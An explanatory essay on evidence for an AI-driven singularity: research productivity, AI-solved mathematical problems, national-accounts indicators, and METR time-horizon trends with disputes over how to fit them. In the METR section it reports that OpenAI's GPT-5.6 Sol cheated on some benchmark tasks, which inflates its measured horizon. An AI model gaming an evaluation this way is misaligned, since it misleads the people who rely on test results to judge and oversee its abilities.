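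No positive value of λ makes β negative here, because effort rose while growth fell, so progress must have become harder. The same reasoning gives a positive β for chips, where effort rose and growth stayed constant.

One route to a singularity does not describe the past century. If technology had made further progress so much easier that even a fixed number of researchers would produce an explosion, research productivity should have risen, but it fell almost everywhere Bloom and colleagues looked. The exceptions are one measure for cotton and the early cancer data, in which life-years saved per trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. Young fields may therefore go through a period in which ideas get easier to find.

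Falling research productivity is compatible with both steady exponential growth and a singularity in the other cases, where ideas get harder to find and research effort keeps growing. The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* points out that if the difficulty of finding ideas were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates indicate how strong the feedback would have to be. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, each 1% improvement in technology would have to raise research effort by more than 3.4%. Since the 1930s, US research effort has grown by about 2.9% for each 1% rise in productivity, and much of that growth had causes other than better technology. With a β of 0.2, as for chips, the threshold would be 0.2%. Determining which β is closer to the one for AI research requires data on AI itself.

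### More patents but less growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They linked 45 years of patents to data on all US firms and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input has risen. Patenting responds to additional research as strongly as before, or more strongly. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The decline has been in the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for.

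Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay about the 2025 version of the paper, reports a 50% rise in patents per unit of research spending since 1977, though the figure is uncertain enough that there may have been no rise.

One objection is that firms may be filing patents for smaller advances. Fort and colleagues checked this by measuring breakthrough patents, those whose text differs most from earlier patents and most resembles later ones. According to Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many of these per dollar of research as in 1977. The 2025 version of their paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, more cautiously reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. However, the average patent's effect on its owner's share price has fallen, so either the inventions are worth less or firms find it harder to profit from them.

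The two studies disagree partly because they measure research output differently. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything that keeps a good idea from being used looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of farmers not buying better seeds, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or think them risky. Crop yields would then stagnate even if plant breeders were as inventive as ever. Fort and colleagues use patents to count inventions, but firms can change how many patents they file per invention.

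Both findings can be true at once, even if inventions are adopted without difficulty. Suppose each researcher produces the same number of patents every year, and each patent adds one item to a stock of inventions. As the stock grows, each new item adds a smaller percentage to it, so growth per researcher falls while patents per researcher stay constant. If each doubling of the stock raises the economy's productivity by 23%, β for productivity is 3.4, which is Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

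The β implied by patents therefore depends on what a patent is worth. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that patents per unit of research have risen, as Fort and colleagues found.

| Measure of output | Output per unit of research | β |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of US productivity | Fell | About 3.4 |
| Patents that each improve technology by a fixed percentage | Rose | Below 0 |
| Patents that each add a fixed amount to technology | Rose | Below 1 |

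If β were below zero, even a fixed number of researchers could produce a singularity. Technology would also have been accelerating sharply for decades, because research effort and output per researcher have both been rising. The economy shows no sign of this, so it is hard to believe that each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage, unless most of the gains go unused. It is more plausible that each patent adds a fixed amount, and a β between 0 and 1 is compatible with ideas getting harder to find.

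Fort and colleagues' finding on growth that patents don't explain suggests that part of the slowdown has causes outside research. Asterisk attributes it to weaker competition, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones and that lagging firms no longer catch up with the leaders. If so, Bloom and colleagues' β for the whole economy is too high, because it includes the effects of weaker competition as well as the difficulty of research.

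A lower β makes a singularity easier to reach, but slow adoption makes it harder. In the economic feedback loop, inventions have to raise output before that output can fund more research. If inventions spread slowly, this feedback is weak, even if researchers are very productive. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle for a company that uses its own inventions, as an AI company does when its models help to build their successors.

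### Time saved and growing backlogs

AI might change both the amount of research effort and what that effort produces. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week.

If a scientist works 45 hours a week and spends all the saved time on research, those 45 hours now achieve what used to take 52. That is equivalent to having about 16% more researchers. Since the 1930s, US research effort has grown by that much about every three and a half years. The time savings would raise the pace of progress once, and would keep accelerating it only if they continued to increase.

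The hours are also the scientists' own estimates, and they measure research input rather than discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

This resembles Aghion and colleagues' model, where the tasks that machines cannot do hold back the rest. A count of innovations can therefore depend on which stage of research it measures. The number of hypotheses could rise steeply while the number of confirmed results hardly changes. If AI later speeds up testing too, confirmed results could rise quickly for a while as scientists work through the backlog, even if the rate of new hypotheses has stopped rising.

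### Famous mathematical problems

In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof, so testing is less of a bottleneck. During 2026, AI settled several problems that had been open for decades:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).
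- By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).
- In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).
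- In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

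The rate of innovation on major mathematical problems has clearly risen sharply. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians solved only one in the next 25 years.

Solving more problems does not necessarily mean that research productivity has risen. Suppose that AI companies solved five times as many famous problems as the year before but used ten times as much computing power on mathematics. The number of problems solved per unit of computing power would have halved. A full measure of effort would also include the time mathematicians spent guiding the models and all the failed attempts on other problems, which a list of successes leaves out.

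The burst could also be temporary. Famous open problems built up over many decades, and each new ability lets AI solve those that were just out of reach. Once it has solved them, the count may fall even if AI keeps improving, because the remaining problems are harder or because mathematicians take time to agree on new ones that matter as much. AI companies also choose these problems partly for their fame. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics.

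We also can't learn much about feedback from these results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not obviously help anyone build a better AI model, so even a rapid series of such proofs would not necessarily speed up AI research. Such results are evidence of the models' abilities, which may also be useful in AI research.

Measuring the returns would require choosing a large set of open problems in advance and recording the computing power and human time used in every attempt, including the failures. Comparing successive models on that set would show whether solutions are taking less computing power and time, and whether that decline is faster than the rise in difficulty of the remaining problems.

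## National accounts: productivity, capital's share and other indicators

National accounts record what a country produces, earns and invests. If machines began to drive ever-faster growth, output should accelerate, the owners of machines should receive a larger share of the country's income, and computers should make up more of its capital. The economist William Nordhaus tested for such changes in the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He first circulated the paper in 2015, and each version concludes that the singularity is not near.

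### Growth driven by computers

Nordhaus starts from the point that fast progress in computing does not by itself make the whole economy grow fast. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect on growth depends on how easily computers can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

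Whether cheaper computing raises or lowers its share of spending depends on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1. Suppose the price of computing halves. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, and their spending on it rises by 19% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and spending on it falls by 13% relative to wages. After many halvings, computing accounts for nearly all spending if the elasticity is 1.25. If it is 0.8, computing accounts for hardly any, and growth comes to depend on the input that improves most slowly.

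The model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which improves at a fixed rate h. If the elasticity is above 1, information capital eventually dominates production, and output then grows at a rate of

g = h − d + s · (Y/K)

Here Y is output, K is the capital stock (earlier, K was a ceiling), s is the share of output invested, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. As computers improve, each unit of capital produces more, so Y/K rises at the rate h and output growth rises with it. For example, if h is 10%, d is 5% and investment at first adds 10% a year to the capital stock, output grows by 15% a year at the start, 25% after seven years, 45% after 14 and 85% after 21.

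This growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite at a finite date, because computers improve by the same percentage every year, however large the economy gets. A finite-time singularity would require a further feedback loop in which higher output or better computers made technology improve faster, as in the models of Davidson and colleagues. In the January 2017 revision, Nordhaus instead defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

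In his main simulation, the number of workers is constant, h is 10% and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital eventually receives almost all income, but wages also rise at an accelerating rate because labour receives a shrinking share of a much larger total.

### Nordhaus's tests

The table summarises the tests in the 2017 revision, which uses data up to about 2015.

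| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and the data cannot show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
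| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up overall, although computers' share fell in the latest period | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | No broad acceleration in the industries that use information technology | Negative |

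The last test addresses the objection that statistics miss much of the benefit of digital products. If computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that buy them would appear to become more productive for no visible reason.

Accounts of the paper differ on the number of tests. The 2017 revision introduces five and then adds the one on mismeasurement. It also has a separate test of consumer spending, which Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* counts as the first. The technology site Futurism counts seven, including an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods. That sign isn't on the 2017 list, so Futurism was probably describing the earlier draft. Futurism and the 2017 revision both report two positive results.

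The consumer test is whether people spend a growing share of their money on goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. If they do, fast-improving industries count for more in the total and overall growth rises. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories since 1929 and found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on information technology did rise as its prices fell. Even a strong positive result would have meant faster growth but not a singularity, which in his model can only come from production.

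For the two positive results, Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. Extending the trend since 2000 in a straight line puts this at about 2100, give or take 20 years. The same method, applied to information capital's share of all capital, puts the singularity more than a century away.

However, if the model is right, the straight line probably gives too late a date, because effective capital in the model grows faster and faster, and so capital's share also rises faster until it gets close to 100%. If the model is wrong, the line gives no useful date.

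### Stanford's tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 US data series and keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab launched this newer set of indicators in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July.

The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also dropped unrecorded productivity growth, which is by definition missing from the standard accounts, but it plans to add a measure later.

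The paper drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise at first and fall later. Companies may build up a lot of capital before automation raises output much, but later each unit of capital should produce more and more. Nordhaus's own equation also implies a falling ratio, since growth accelerates because output per unit of capital (Y/K) rises. He expected the ratio to rise because he adjusted capital for quality, so that a computer twice as good counts as two.

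To rate a series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates how the series might have moved after 2019 if it had fluctuated in its usual way around the trend's value for 2010. The rating depends on where the actual average over the past year ranks among these simulations. The table gives the thresholds and the number of series at each rating. It also shows how many of the 12 would reach each rating on average if they all only fluctuated around their 2010 trend values.

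| Rating | Rank among simulations | Expected by chance | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 95th percentile or higher | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Mild evidence | 80th to 95th percentile | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Neutral | 20th to 80th percentile | 7.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 20th percentile or lower | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

More ratings are positive than chance would produce, and none are contradictory. But several of the series overlap, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

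The strong ratings are for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets. Both ratings depend on using 2010 as the reference point. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since 1997. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 value and may well get a strong rating, even though it is still rising at the same rate. The lab deliberately chose a method that counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. According to its notes, both series are continuing long upward trends. A strong rating therefore does not mean that growth has accelerated or that AI is the cause.

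The indicators rated mild in July were real interest rates, electricity generation, software's share of software and research assets, and computing equipment's share of all business equipment. Computing equipment's share fell from 2000 until 2015 and has since recovered only to its level in the early 2000s, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). No growth explosion followed when the share was last this high.

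Growth in output, total factor productivity and output per hour would have to rise in any growth explosion, and all three are rated neutral. The network-adjusted capital share, a less familiar measure, is also rated neutral. It is the share of customers' spending on a product, such as electronics, that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting both the manufacturer and every supplier down the chain. If it reached 100%, machines would be making more machines with no human labour at any stage, so it comes closer than most of the other indicators to measuring whether the feedback loop through hardware has closed. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling.

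### An investment boom and productivity growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), up from 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. At that annual rate, output grew by about 1.1% within the quarter.

The first estimate for the quarter was 3.4%. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of the revision to new figures for software prices. If software was cheaper than statisticians first thought, the same spending bought more of it, so real investment was higher. The government will publish another estimate on 23 December.

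AI clearly contributed to this growth. In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, and total business investment grew at its fastest rate since 2020 (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft rose from 1.33% of US output in 2025 to 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026 (Understanding AI, *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, 2026).

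Investment can raise growth without any improvement in productivity. The accounts include a new data centre in output when a company builds it, even if it later stands idle. The five companies' extra spending comes to about 1% of US output, so it could have added at most about one percentage point to a year's growth. The actual effect was smaller, because the companies spend some of the money abroad and import many of the chips. To add as much to growth next year, their spending would have to rise by another 1% of output. Steady spending, however high, adds nothing to growth until the data centres make the economy more productive.

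Much of this spending also adds to AI research effort, but the accounts do not show how much progress that effort produces.

Productivity figures are a better guide. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also gives averages for whole business cycles, which are less noisy: 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since late 2019. These figures came out before the upward revision to output, so later estimates may be somewhat higher.

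That is a real improvement, but it has several possible causes. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, even if technology doesn't improve, and when less productive workers leave. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article carried by The Nightly, points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction, and to a sharp fall in temporary employment. Suppose 90 workers each produce 100 units and another ten each produce 50. If five of those ten leave, average output rises by 2.5% while total output falls by 2.6%.

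AI's own contribution depends on how many people use it, how much of their work they use it for, and how much it helps. The same article cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. If they used it for a tenth of their hours and got a quarter more done in those hours, output per hour across the economy would be about 1% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

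Total factor productivity, which adjusts for the extra equipment, has not accelerated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that it grew 0.8% in private business in 2025, slightly below the 1.0% a year that Nordhaus found for 2000 to 2014.

### Why capital's share is rising

The Tribune reports that labour received 53.0% of output in the same business sector in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of just under half a percentage point a year, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80%. The fall in labour's share is the best support for his model in the accounts, but it has too many other explanations to be strong evidence.

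Nordhaus notes that his measure of capital's share includes depreciation, mineral royalties, interest and some income from people's own work, and that some economists attribute much of its rise to housing or faulty measurement. Weaker competition, which Asterisk blames for part of the slowdown in growth, would also raise profits at the expense of wages.

Depreciation matters especially during an AI boom. A chip that lasts four years has to earn a quarter of its price every year just to pay for its replacement, while an office building that lasts 50 years has to earn only a fiftieth. When companies shift investment from buildings to chips, capital's measured share can rise even if its owners are no better off.

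The timing does not fit AI well either. Nordhaus found the faster rise in capital's share in data from 2000 to 2015, years before companies sold large language models.

### Interest rates as an early signal

Productivity and income shares describe what has already happened, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Companies that expect high returns from new machines are also willing to pay more for loans. Real interest rates, which exclude inflation, might therefore rise before growth does.

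In the textbook formula, the real interest rate is a constant for impatience plus expected consumption growth times a number that economists often set at about 1. Suppose investors were certain that growth would be 2% a year for eight years and then 30% a year for two. Average growth over the decade would be 7.6% a year, so the ten-year interest rate would be 5.6 percentage points higher than if growth stayed at 2%. A rise that large would be unmistakable, but if investors gave this future only a 10% chance, the rate would rise by about 0.4 points, which ordinary movements could hide.

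Stanford's tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. Its rating rose from neutral in June to mild in July, though the lab described rates in both months as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

AI companies' borrowing could also raise interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. Understanding AI notes that capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now exceeds the cash from their operations, so they need outside money. Government deficits and central bank policy affect rates too. Low rates show only that investors do not expect explosive growth, and investors can be wrong.

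Economists disagree about whether real interest rates should rise or fall as growth accelerates. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus writes that they fall to zero. That is hard to reconcile with his own equation, in which the output from each extra unit of capital keeps rising, so its return should rise too. Stanford's expectation of rising rates fits the equation better.

### The reciprocal test

If growth is hyperbolic, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. US output per hour grew by an average of 1.5% a year in the first of the two business cycles and 2.2% in the second, which gives reciprocals of 67 and 45. The midpoints of the cycles are about nine years apart, and a line through them reaches zero in 2043.

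That date is not credible, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points, and this one eventually reaches zero whenever the later growth rate is higher. The date is also extremely sensitive to small errors. If underlying growth in the current cycle were 1.8% instead of 2.2%, the date would be 2070, and at 2.6% it would be 2036.

Quarterly figures are even less useful. Output per hour grew at annual rates of 2.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third. A line through the reciprocals of these two rates reaches zero in late December 2026.

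Total factor productivity shows the opposite. Its reciprocal was 100 for 2000 to 2014 and 125 for 2025, so it has moved away from zero, although a single year is weak evidence of a trend. Over a longer period, the reciprocal fell until the 1950s and later rose, as the reciprocal for world population did after the 1960s. The US data show no long, straight-line fall towards zero on which to base a forecast.

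### Why the accounts may show it late

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is overrated as a measure of AI progress, because AI could have its most important effects before growth accelerates. An AI company might use its best models internally for months to build better ones before selling access to any of them. During that time, the national accounts would record little more than the company's spending on chips and salaries.

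Even after the products go on sale, a small industry has little effect on total growth. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year. Total growth is only 3% in the first year, then 4%, 6% and 9%. It rises only because AI becomes a larger share of the economy, while each part keeps growing at the same rate. Rising growth at this stage would therefore not show that the returns to research were increasing.

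Automation's effect on output per hour can also appear very late. In Nordhaus's example of aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none removes the limit on it. In Aghion and colleagues' model of research, growth can likewise stay steady until machines take over the last task. Neutral readings for output and productivity are therefore good evidence that no economy-wide explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence about whether AI research is close to one.

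## Trends in AI capability: exponential or hyperbolic

Measurements of AI systems could show an acceleration well before the national accounts do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. It has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but its doubling time has shortened, and analysts disagree about whether the growth is hyperbolic.

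### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the remaining tasks.

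Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and b is about 0.6. Its odds of success are even on a 12-hour task, 1.5 to 1 on a six-hour task, and 4 to 1 on a task of about 70 minutes, which is its 80% time horizon.

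The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. It also depends on the type of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

### A shorter doubling time

METR (2026) later enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The table compares doubling times under the two versions, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

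| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days and almost sevenfold with one of 131 days. Unless the measurements are wrong, growth has therefore been faster than exponential over the whole period.

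The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. For models since 2023, the new tasks alone cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131, because they lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. But progress on the original tasks also accelerated. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used them to estimate a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

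Exponential and superexponential curves have both produced inaccurate forecasts. *AI 2027* included a superexponential line on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against that line, and Claude Opus 4.6 was still far below it two months into 2026. The old exponential was too slow. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, it implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, so Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about half a year early.

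### Running out of difficult tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact.

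No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the curve depends heavily on the assumed formula. A March 2026 METR analysis shows that failing a few very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

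Other reasonable choices also matter:

- Different curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.
- Leaving out tasks that are publicly available lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.
- Correcting an error in the original fitting method lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

The human completion times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are probably the most overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes.

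These problems affect recent models most, so they could create a false acceleration, but correcting for them changes the doubling time only slightly. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 138 days. With the corrected horizon, it doubled every 151 days, still well below 196.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, likewise finds that doubling times change by less than 10% under different treatments of the human completion times. An error that doubles every horizon raises the trend line without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary expert, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler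 did not have the data to test this.

By mid-2026, METR could no longer measure the best models reliably. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon for the model of 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 20 months of progress.

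METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

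Progress on real work may also be slower than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the 80% horizon for research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but the comparison is a reason not to treat METR's horizon as a general measure of research ability.

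### One dispute over a hyperbola

In its original study, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a forum user claimed the opposite. The proposed curve was

H = C / (T − t)^q

where H is the horizon, T is the date of the singularity and C sets the scale. The exponent q is related to the feedback exponent by p = 1 + 1/q, so q = 1 is the curve that von Foerster fitted to world population.

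The fit put the singularity in late 2025 with q = 1, in May 2026 with q = 2 and in November 2026 with q = 3. All three dates have passed. The fit kept improving as q rose to 40, which should have been a warning, because p is then only 1.025 and the curve is nearly exponential.

Another user checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. It then measured both curves' errors on the horizons, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. Fitting the exponential to the horizons as well reduced its total squared error from 1.29 to 0.107. The hyperbola with q = 2 had an error of 0.141 in the first version of this check and 0.209 in a second. The original poster accepted the correction.

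The scale determines how much each model's error affects the fit. Suppose a curve gives 1.5 minutes for an early model whose horizon is 1 minute, and 110 minutes for a later model whose horizon is 100 minutes. On a linear scale, the errors are 0.5 and 10 minutes, so the later model's squared error is 400 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the errors depend only on ratios, and the early model's squared error is about 18 times as large because the curve misses its horizon by 50% rather than 10%.

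The exponential fitted to the horizons themselves doubles every 137 days. This is close to the 135-day doubling time for 2025 alone and far from the doubling time since 2019, because the early models had almost no influence on the fit.

Fitting on a logarithmic scale is better here because METR's errors are proportional, typically a factor of about two in each direction. On that scale, the hyperbola with q = 2 fit much worse than the exponential. But a logarithmic fit gives full weight to old models such as GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds at most. If feedback began only recently, including them could hide it.

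In the same check, a doubly exponential curve fitted about as well as the exponential but implied much faster growth later. An S-curve fitted slightly better, partly because it had an extra adjustable parameter, and implied that growth would soon slow. The data up to GPT-5 were compatible with all three curves.

### Horizons relative to human reliability

A different argument for a hyperbola starts from the fact that people also fail long tasks. According to a curve fitted to their results, METR's human participants succeeded on about 22% of 16-hour tasks. A model can therefore be measured by the task length up to which it is more reliable than those people, instead of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

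Let x be the number of times a one-minute task must double to reach a given length. The logarithm of the odds of success is then roughly a − s·x, where a describes performance on short tasks and s is how steeply it falls. Writing a_h and s_h for the human values, the model's line crosses the human line at

x = (a − a_h) / (s − s_h)

For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and s is 0.58, compared with 2.55 and 0.39 for people. The lines cross at about 4.5 hours, although GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2.3 hours. If a later model's success falls no more steeply than people's, the horizon set by the crossing becomes infinite, because the denominator reaches zero when the slopes are equal.

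This measure had been doubling every 1.9 months. A hyperbola fitted it better than an exponential, even after a penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter, and implied that models would overtake METR's participants on tasks of every length around the middle of 2026. The success rate of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell with task length almost exactly as slowly as the participants' did, so its horizon on this measure was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

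The analyst who proposed the measure warned against taking that number literally. Critics replied that steepness had not fallen consistently from model to model, and that Claude's shallow curve came partly from unexpected failures on short tasks. Such failures can make a model look better by this measure too. The statistical result also depended on leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The human results are the weakest part. METR has said that its participants had too little incentive to finish the hardest tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 800,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The predicted date of overtaking moves much less, to about the end of 2026.

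Even if x does follow a hyperbola, its becoming infinite means only that a model has caught up with a particular group of people. If s falls by the same amount every year, it reaches the human value in a finite time, and x becomes infinite at that point even though the underlying improvement does not accelerate.

### Five measures and one that curves

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, half-jokingly fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress:

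- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- the number of tokens a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in larger models

A hyperbola whose singularity is far in the future looks like a straight line over a short period. Pedersen therefore tried a range of singularity dates for each measure and looked for one that fitted better than both earlier and later dates. If the fit kept improving as the date moved later, the measure was not curving towards a singularity.

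Of the measures Pedersen examined, only the count of papers had a best-fitting date for a singularity, which fell in 2034. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a steady rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating.

The method is a useful safeguard, because averaging all five measures would have produced a date that four of them did not support. The conclusion about machines is weaker. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could never go to infinity. Copilot's share had only two data points. Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. For the number of papers, he compared the hyperbolic curve only with a straight line and not with an exponential, which also curves upwards.

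### A step, more computing power or a different pace of research

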